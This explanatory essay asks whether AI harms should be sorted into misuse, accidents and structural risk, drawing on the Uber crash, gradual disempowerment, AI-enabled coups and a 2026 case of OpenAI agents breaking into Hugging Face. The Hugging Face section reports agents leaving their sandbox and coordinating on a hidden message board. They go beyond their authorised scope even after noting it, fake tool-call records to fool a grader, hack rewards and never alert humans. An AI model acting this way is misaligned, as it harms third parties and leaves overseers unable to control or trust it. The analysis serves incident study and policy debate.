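The AI safety writers Steven Byrnes and Rob Bensinger defended a version of the distinction more than a year before Ngo's talk. They were commenting on David Krueger's post (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Krueger objected partly to the word "accident", which he thought excused negligent developers.

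Byrnes asked how else to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone as those people wanted. He said that people new to the subject often assume he means the second case, and that they go on assuming it after he has repeatedly corrected them. They regard an AI system that kills people against its makers' wishes as science fiction, but think a villain with a powerful weapon could really happen. If he is right, a term that covers both cases will leave many people thinking only about the villain.

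This is one person's experience of talking to newcomers, and he described it before the incidents of 2026. Someone who has since read about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face may find the first situation easier to imagine. But the two cases are still easy to confuse, because news reports can use "AI-powered attack" for either.

Bensinger's test is whether the developers intended the bad thing the AI did, regardless of whether they were good or bad people. He applied it to a would-be dictator who tries to seize power with an AGI but fails to align it, so it pursues some other goal. Bensinger counted this as an accident, because what the dictator wanted makes no difference if he cannot get the system to do it.

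This is useful for attacks like GTG-1002, because a single operation can contain both kinds of harm. If a criminal sends an agent to rob one company and it also shuts down a hospital he never mentioned, the robbery is misuse and the shutdown is autonomous harm. He may well deserve punishment for both, but only the shutdown is evidence that the agent exceeds its orders. An agent's failures can also protect the victims, as Claude's false claims did to some extent, so making agents more obedient would also make them more useful to criminals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this trade-off.

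Krueger was not persuaded. He asked whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or only knowing that one's actions would cause it. He also doubted that intentions are definite enough to support the distinction, and called them incomplete specifications. The clinic manager, for example, had never considered a break-in, so she had neither permitted nor forbidden it.

Byrnes eventually agreed that "accident vs misuse" was a poor dichotomy. His example was a war in which both sides' AGIs do roughly what their generals want and humanity dies in the crossfire, which is neither misuse nor an accident as he uses the words. He still thought there was a "pretty solid" line between an AGI doing what its designers specifically intended and one doing something they never wanted. He regarded unclear intentions as edge cases, but they may be fairly common for agents that work from short instructions.

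### Where the distinction changes a decision

A developer does not need to know why an agent is attacking someone before stopping it. Ngo's advice to treat human-ordered and autonomous attacks alike is therefore right for the first hours. The target's owner can follow it for longer, because a patch works regardless of who or what started the attack. The developer needs to know the cause when deciding whether to restore the model for other users.

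The victim rarely has the evidence needed to find the cause. Any instruction would be in the developer's or deployer's records, and the user may have lied in it. Anthropic could link GTG-1002 to China partly because its operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Such clues will be less useful if agents run around the clock, and Bollinger and colleagues warn that timing is easy to fake. They put more trust in mismatches, such as when an agent does far more than its task requires or uses state-level skill for a trivial goal. A mismatch suggests that something odd is happening, but it cannot show by itself whether a person asked for it.

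The distinction also matters for research. According to *Alignment is not all you need*, society can tackle most misuse with existing measures, such as those against bioterrorism, and by making likely targets more resilient, but nobody is sure how to solve misalignment, even after years of work. The paper may be too optimistic about misuse, but there is a real danger in merging the two problems. A company could report steady progress against "misaligned coalitions" because it had become good at catching criminals, without learning more about why its agents exceed their instructions.

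A case can fit more than one category even if the categories are kept separate. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and the concentration of power as separate kinds of disaster but allows them to overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself. They would use defences against both misuse and misalignment, and they leave open whether such combinations also need their own defences.

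## Was the Hugging Face attack of 2026 rogue AI or human failure?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. No malicious person took part, and people have argued ever since about whether to call the attack rogue AI or a failure by OpenAI. OpenAI and METR each published a long report on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two reports agree on most of the facts, so the argument is mainly about how to interpret them.

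### From a message board to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company wanted to measure the agents' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other, but they could download software packages through a shared internal service.

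Since May, agents in training had been leaving notes for each other in that service and using it to reach the internet. OpenAI had several chances to notice this before the attack, and two more signs appeared afterwards.

| Date | Warning sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
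| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the shared service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known holes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
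| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test, and the next day connected its agents with the intrusion |

Rebuilding the service wiped the old notes. By the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task had found a new way to leave messages, and within a few hours more than 50 others had joined it. METR counted about 1,200 agents on this message board by 13 July. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

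The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They avoided relying on this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check each run's record and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Much of what they did next was meant to fool this grader. Agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify the records of their own actions and find out how the grading worked. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would give the others information.

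The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier runs. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and roughly 700 had joined in. OpenAI says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained a limited amount of other private data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

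OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including every main coordinator that METR identified, shut down at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

The agents were trying to fool a grader that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned full marks without attacking anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

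OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. It also began requiring software to monitor agents' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences and for the details of the hack, so that others could study it.

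### What the outside investigators were allowed to examine

METR's report is the main check on OpenAI's account, but OpenAI set limits on it. The investigators worked at the company's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards in May and the days up to 19 July, when agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network.

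The two organisations agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, such as what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid anything. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the company had responded properly. The questions also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

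OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed no more than thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

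The investigators needed AI help because they had about 1,300 transcripts to read, most of them extremely long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did much of the reading. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Message counts are fairly reliable because simple text searches can produce them, but counts of what agents were thinking or trying to do are much rougher.

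### The case for human failure

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in an interview summarised by the institute that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the attack. She thinks OpenAI benefits from talk of autonomy because it excuses the company while making its models look "extremely powerful and unstoppable". In July she had objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as saying that people were confusing autonomy with "faulty reward functions" on a task the AI had been directed to do.

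Eryk Salvaggio makes the case in more detail in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. OpenAI, he writes, turned off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them tasks with no answer and no way to quit, left them a way to reach the internet and did not monitor what happened. He also objects to describing the agents as 1,200 conspirators, because he sees them as one model run 1,200 times, with 1,000 or so chances to repeat the same mistake. He worries that people who use the word "rogue" stop looking at the decisions people made in building and launching the system.

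A blog post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, intensified this argument about words. The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* warns that word choices can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticises Patel for speculating about the frustration the agents "felt", and notes that neither report mentions civilisations.

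OpenAI's figures support much of this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. OpenAI also left a gap in its monitoring. It used software to read agents' reasoning during much of its other work, but not during these tests. It now says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

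Some of the claims go too far, though. GPT-5.6 Sol kept the safety training of the public version, and the agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with controls on what they could reach, so the models did not lose every safety mechanism. The agents got out partly through previously unknown flaws in the package service, which are harder to blame on a lack of basic engineering. But OpenAI had already seen agents break out through the same service, and fixing the particular flaws they had used was a weak response. Kapoor and Narayanan's appeal to known precautions is stronger here, because properly separating the agents from the internet does not require predicting each flaw.

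A "faulty reward function" is also an incomplete explanation. The agents could have scored full marks on the test by submitting flags they already had, so the scoring did not require an attack. The fault arose earlier, in training, where OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards after probing or exploiting the systems around them. OpenAI also found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. This reward hacking supports Khlaaf's view that people made the problem, and it also means the tendency carried over from training to a test that did not reward it.

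The suspicion that OpenAI gained from the story is plausible but hard to test. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the first announcement was a "PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The August report is less flattering, since it describes how staff saw warning signs and let the test continue. But it also calls the attack an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models faced impossible tasks and received messages from other agents. That description is generous to OpenAI, because more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, the company had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

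### The case for calling it autonomous

OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed" if they lack proper safeguards. Salvaggio agrees that nobody sat at a computer and told the models to hack Hugging Face. The agents did, however, give each other orders. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but carried on after another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when given a tool for doing so, and believes that they extended this behaviour to unfamiliar agents working on different tasks.

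METR's most important finding is that the agents recognised they were exceeding their authorization. They had been instructed to use only the intended flaw. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, and none did so.

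The economist Kenneth Rogoff wrote in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that the models had broken no explicit rule and had just found a more efficient route to their goal. METR's account of the instructions contradicts that claim, but not his broader point that AI amplified minor human errors.

A model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what it "knows", as Anthropic's experience showed, and METR checked for this kind of awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts. But in some cases the writing matched a change in behaviour. One agent suggested to the others that it email a dataset's owner to ask for access, then dropped the idea when another agent rejected it as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system. OpenAI also quotes agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part. So the models could apply a limit, but usually did not. The transcripts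 matter more under Salvaggio's own theory that a model's language is its reasoning. If he is right, the sentence about being out of scope was part of that reasoning and failed to stop it.

The agents also drifted away from their assignment. METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, but 66 also wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. This is hard to describe as just doing their assigned task, although a habit of cooperation learned in training could explain it without any desire for power.

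Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in an essay quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. She fears that future swarms will hide their tracks better and that companies could cover the problem up, so the next warning may be less clear.

The percentage is a feeling about distance that nobody can check against a scale. The essay also goes beyond what the investigation could show, because her report did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse. The worry that agents hid their tracks has better support. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked as small tests, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found that the agents wanted to deceive the automated grader and rarely tried to hide from people.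 They had little need to hide from people, since OpenAI took 11 days from the start of the new message board to notice anything was wrong.

*A big week for AI denialism*, published in the newsletter Platformer, had already replied to the sceptics in July. The article, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called the attack the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an operation, and complained that few people would face the implications. It said the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR later concluded that the main motive was to learn how the grader worked, though OpenAI's August post still gives more weight to the search for solutions. On either account, Platformer was right that an autonomous agent system designed the attack.

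### Was it a normal accident?

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay offers a third reading, calling the attack a "normal accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term in 1984 for accidents that complicated systems produce in ordinary operation. Small faults, each tolerable by itself, combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one passes quickly to the next, the damage spreads before people can step in.

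Much of the Hugging Face case fits this pattern. On its own, a broken task only wastes an agent's time, a shared download service saves engineers work, and a persistent model is useful for long projects. Together, they gave many stuck agents a reason to look for a way out and a shared place to contact each other. Once inside Hugging Face's systems, the agents went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

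Perrow's theory fits the two months before the attack less well. Staff had time to act on what they saw in May and June, and an accident preceded by several warnings is less "normal" than one without any. This reading also differs from Khlaaf's here. If the attack followed from basic negligence, competent engineers could have prevented it, whereas Perrow's theory suggests that competent engineers will still have such accidents as long as they build systems like this.

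The essay compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988. In both cases, people launched software to measure something, and it spread into other people's computers and did damage that nobody intended. The comparison shows that software can do autonomous harm without having a mind, and that its makers can still be at fault.

But the worm followed its code, including a bug that made it copy itself too often. A programmer could have found that bug by reading the program, and a corrected version would have spread less. OpenAI's agents changed their methods when something blocked them. After OpenAI closed the holes they had used in June, the agents found others within about a day. Nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face by reading the instructions for ExploitGym.

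### Who wanted it, who carried it out and who could have prevented it

Nobody wanted the break-in, but OpenAI's on-call staff knew by 27 June that agents were misusing the shared service and let the test continue. That was careless, so the case could count as misuse in the wide sense. Misuse in the narrow sense would require that someone expected an attack on another company and accepted it, and there is no sign that anyone did.

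People had built and started the test, but the agents carried out the attack. No human chose Hugging Face as a target, approved the use of the credentials or helped when the agents got stuck. The attack was therefore autonomous harm, unlike GTG-1002's espionage campaign. That would be true even if every agent were as mindless as Salvaggio thinks.

OpenAI was in the best position to prevent the attack. The makers of ExploitGym could have removed impossible tasks, which they estimate at 30 to 40% of the total, and Hugging Face and the maker of the package service both had flaws in their software. But OpenAI had trained the models, chosen their permissions and run the test, so it was the developer, deployer and user, and could not shift the blame among those roles. Whether the law can hold a company responsible for hacking it did not knowingly order is a separate question.

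So the main claims of the two sides are compatible. OpenAI was negligent, and its agents did something no person had asked for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell combines the two views in the Los Angeles Times' *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026), saying that AI systems are now "doing felonies by themselves" and that AI is a product governments can regulate. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a similar but more sceptical position. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but says that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

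This agreement is easy to miss because "rogue" has two meanings. The agents were rogue in the sense that they acted outside what their operators had authorised. The evidence is weak that they had turned against people to pursue their own aims, since most of what they did served a misguided attempt to pass a test. Khlaaf rejects the claim that they were rogue in this second sense, while OpenAI's statement that no human directed the actions requires only the first.

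### Would it happen again under better engineering?

The two sides mainly disagree about what risk would remain if a company took basic precautions. Those who blame human failure think that working tasks, a sealed sandbox and live monitoring would have prevented the attack. People who stress autonomy expect the same tendencies to appear elsewhere even with these precautions.

The closest thing to an experiment on this question took place between 5 and 8 July. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and erased the message board. About a day after testing resumed, agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access, so fixing individual weaknesses did not remove the behaviour. The episode is weaker evidence about thorough isolation, which OpenAI had not tried. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the first message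 board was running. Because of OpenAI's earlier failure, it may have learned to look for one, which a model trained in a secure environment might not have done.

On 19 July, agents running a different model also regained administrator control of the shared service, using material that the earlier agents had left behind. This model came from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, but had different later training. The fault therefore extended beyond one research prototype. However, the second model was operating in the same weak environment, and the earlier agents had already done the most difficult work.

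The best evidence for the optimists comes from OpenAI's tests after the attack. When the company ran models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but if outsiders confirm them, they suggest that fairly ordinary measures change how agents behave as well as what they can reach.

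Even a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when there are many agents. Suppose 5% of agents would attack an outside system without those measures, and 0.05% would with them. In a test with 20,000 agents, about ten would still try. Each of the others would be less likely to join them, but in July one agent's request for help was enough to start the message board.

Monitoring has a similar weakness, because an alert prevents harm only if someone has to act on it. OpenAI's claim that it would have received a warning in time is credible, but staff did receive a warning on 27 June and decided to let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

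Similar conduct at Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute shows that the problem is not unique to OpenAI's staff or models, although those cases also involved tests with faulty limits. The Nation lists further hacks by OpenAI's agents, including attacks on a German wiki and on RubyGems, a code library that much of the software industry relies on. The researchers who uncovered the RubyGems attack say that the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI calls the agents' actions "benign". If these hacks came after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, they are evidence against better engineering as a remedy. Otherwise, they may be further results of the same poor containment.

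To settle the question, someone would have to give the same models hard and impossible tasks in a sealed environment, let them stop and report that a task is broken, and count how often they still try to get out. Counting only successful break-ins would be misleading, because a good sandbox could prevent them all without reducing the number of attempts. METR's investigators were well placed to study this, but the agreement with OpenAI did not cover it.

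## Which harms does the division miss?

The argument over the Hugging Face attack was partly about how far back to look for its causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had raised this problem in 2019. They argued that people who sort risks into misuse and accidents look only at the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way. As a result, they said, policy also focuses on that step, through ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

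Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look at structure as well, meaning the incentives and surroundings that make a harmful decision likely. In their analogy, if almost any hiker could have set off an avalanche, it is more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who was walking on it. They also cite the railways of 1914. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to cause the First World War, though others dispute it.

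### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

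The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a more complicated account nine months later. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) confirms that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she was crossing the road.

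The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car.

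The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, based on the recorded speeds. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so its stopping distance from 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) was 19.3²/(2 × 9.0), or about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at much less than 39 mph. The lack of braking mattered, but so did the vision system, which had already used up more than four seconds.

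The car also had a human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked what they were doing. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

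| Framing | What it would recommend | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, in the wide sense | Punish the operator and keep phones out of test cars | Uber had removed the second operator and rarely supervised the first |
| Accident | Fix the software so that it remembers an object's movement | Uber was testing unfinished software without the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes |
| Structure | Make companies submit a safety plan before testing on public roads | The particular software fault, which a company with an approved plan could still have |

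Misuse in the narrow sense would find nothing to correct, since there is no sign that anyone wanted or accepted Herzberg's death.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash, but it addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. These included asking the federal regulator to require companies to submit safety assessments, and asking Arizona to review companies' plans for dealing with inattentive operators before issuing permits. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

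The crash is good evidence for looking further back, but it does not fit the avalanche analogy very well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay much the same even if one party behaved differently. Here, a second operator watching the road might have saved Herzberg's life. Competition also does not fully determine what companies do, since Cruise and Waymo competed with each other and had very different safety outcomes.

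### Negligence between accident and misuse

Uber's engineers did not intend to kill anyone, but the danger of switching off emergency brakes is easy to foresee. David Krueger objected in 2023 to dividing risks into accidents and misuse because of cases like this. He thinks "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who knew the risk or should have known it. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the harm, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

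Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's later scheme, replied that people do blame firms for accidents. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The word "structural" sounded to him more as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes added that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned a lot of blame. But another commenter noted that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" for much the same reason as Krueger.

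Krueger accepted that there was a rhetorical case against "structural", but he worried that people who avoid the idea would conclude that developers simply need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

A finer scale avoids much of this argument about words. Seb Farquhar pointed out in the same discussion that the harms Krueger was describing are negligent but unintended, which puts them between accident and misuse. The law already has names for several levels of fault. Suppose that a company releases an AI agent that deletes some of its customers' files:

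- Intent: the company built the agent to delete them.
- Oblique intent: the company wanted something else, such as a faster product, but knew the agent would delete files.
- Recklessness: the company knew there was a chance of this and released the agent anyway.
- Negligence: the company did not know, but should have, because it skipped an ordinary test.
- Accident: the company tested the agent properly and nobody could have expected it to find the fault.

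Misuse in the narrow sense covers intent and oblique intent. It also covers recklessness, if accepting a chance of harm counts as accepting the harm. It doesn't cover negligence, which can occur together with autonomous harm, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers may also be negligent if they file a chatbot's invented cases without checking them. Companies may be too if they never ask how their chatbots affect vulnerable users.

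Rob Bensinger opposed renaming the whole category after recklessness. He expected researchers who do not feel reckless at work to conclude that the warning is not about them. He also thought the label would draw attention to developers' psychology and away from the properties of the AI. His objection is fair for the name of a research field but weaker for an incident review, because investigators can check which tests a company ran and which warnings its staff received.

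### Losing control without an attacker or a disobedient system

Some harms might not even require negligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as all three come to depend less on people.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But governments and companies also look after people because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. The researchers think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

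The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. Suppose a government neglects its schools, and workers' tax payments fall by a tenth as a result. If workers supply 80% of the government's revenue, it loses 8% of its income and has a strong reason to fix the schools. If AI companies supply most of the revenue and workers only 10%, it loses 1% and has less reason to fix them.

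Competition could bring this about without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. The companies that gain can use their wealth to lobby for rules that favour more automation. Some remedies could also backfire. For example, state support for everyone who has lost their job to AI would make those people even more dependent on the state at a time when it is ceasing to rely on them.

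In the milder outcome, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or other necessities, because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can occur even while each AI system follows its instructions. The systems could then pass tests of their behavior, and a company looking for malicious users would find none.

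*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a separate risk, classing it as unintentional and attributing it to many agents rather than one. It recommends managing much of the risk downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and ensuring people's needs are met. These measures are closer to economic and welfare policy than to safety testing.

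*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while economies still needed human workers, the main cause of the drift would weaken. The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues, but it is a weak counterexample because it was democratic before it found oil and still needs its people to work. The early steps in the argument are plausible on present evidence, but the claim that they could end in human extinction is far more speculative.

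### When the user is the government or the developer

People discussing misuse usually picture outsiders who break the law, such as fraudsters, hackers and terrorists. A developer's usual defences are to refuse their requests, close their accounts or report them to the police. These defences are of little use against a government that makes the law or a developer that controls the model. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse excludes anything the developer intends, so it would not cover a developer that used its own model to take power.

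Suppose a government lawfully buys an AI system to predict protests, and the police use it to stop protests before they start. The officials may sincerely believe they are preventing violence. Nobody has broken into anything and the system works as intended, but citizens have lost one of their last means of resisting a bad government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders.

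*AI-enabled coups* (2025) covers the extreme case, in which a small group could use AI to seize power. Someone planning a coup ordinarily needs many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. If a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI systems did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, the chance would be about 82%. The coup itself would normally be a crime, but much of the preparation, such as buying military AI systems that obey only one leader, might be legal.

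A commenter on that work argues that such a coup would also make it easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. An attempt at misuse could therefore end as autonomous harm on a very large scale.

A coup is misuse even in the narrow sense, so the gap is more in what people imagine and guard against than in the definition. The system for predicting protests is harder to classify because the officials do not consider their actions harmful.

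### A third category or a way of looking at the other two?

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure mainly as a perspective on any risk, including misuse and accidents. For example, misuse has a structural cause when researchers publish a powerful language model to improve their reputations and propagandists then use it to produce misinformation. If structure is a perspective, it makes little sense to ask what share of the risk is structural, as Krueger does when he puts it at "the large majority". It is better to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

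A few risks are neither misuse nor accidents. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to survive an attack with enough weapons to strike back. If AI made hidden missile submarines easy to find, a frightened government might strike first in a crisis. No AI system would have to malfunction or take part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who use this example, say its plausibility remains to be seen.

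A harm framework can cover both situations if its users examine incentives in every case and keep a separate category for harms that involve neither misuse nor a system deviating from what people asked it to do. The Uber crash would then count as autonomous harm with structural causes, because nobody asked the car to drive into Herzberg. Gradual disempowerment would go in the separate category.

The main objection to calling a risk "structural" is that doing so can leave nobody responsible and no clear action to take. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses the term, but one of its authors later came to think that it mostly adds confusing abstraction, and now prefers to say that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They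 expect legal limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, since companies would profit from getting round them.

The objection is much weaker where somebody has the authority to change the incentives. Uber's managers decided to put one operator in each car, and Arizona decided not to review test plans, so someone describing the "pressure" at Uber can still name the people who could have relieved it. No such authority exists between countries. Rivals have sometimes agreed on limits anyway, as in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, but they first had to agree on what the problem was.

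For gradual disempowerment, even that first step is incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Governments would also have to decide in advance what level should make them act, because voters might have little power left to demand a response by the time their loss of influence was obvious.

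## Does reducing one risk raise the other?

A harm framework that distinguishes misuse from autonomous harm can still go wrong if measures against one make the other worse. Some philosophers think this happens when developers align AI systems, because a system that reliably does what its operator wants will do so for a criminal too. Critics of talk about rogue AI make a logically independent claim, that such talk draws attention away from harm people are already suffering.

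### A reliable system also serves bad operators

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the technical argument about AGI, by which they mean systems better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Its main steps are:

1. A misaligned AGI could overpower people, and it would have a reason to, because power and resources help with almost any goal.
2. To prevent this, developers align the AGI, which means making it try to do what its designers or users want.
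3. Anyone who wants to use an AGI to seize power needs it to follow a long plan reliably, which a misaligned AGI would not do.
4. Alignment therefore lowers the risk that AI takes over but removes an obstacle to misuse.

The claim about seeking power is the most disputed. One objection is that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, and trying to get it has drawbacks. Another is that training may produce habits, each triggered by particular situations, rather than a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AGI would be able to plan, and so would notice how useful power is. They call the argument credible but not proven. A reader who rejects it can still accept that reliable systems are more useful to criminals.

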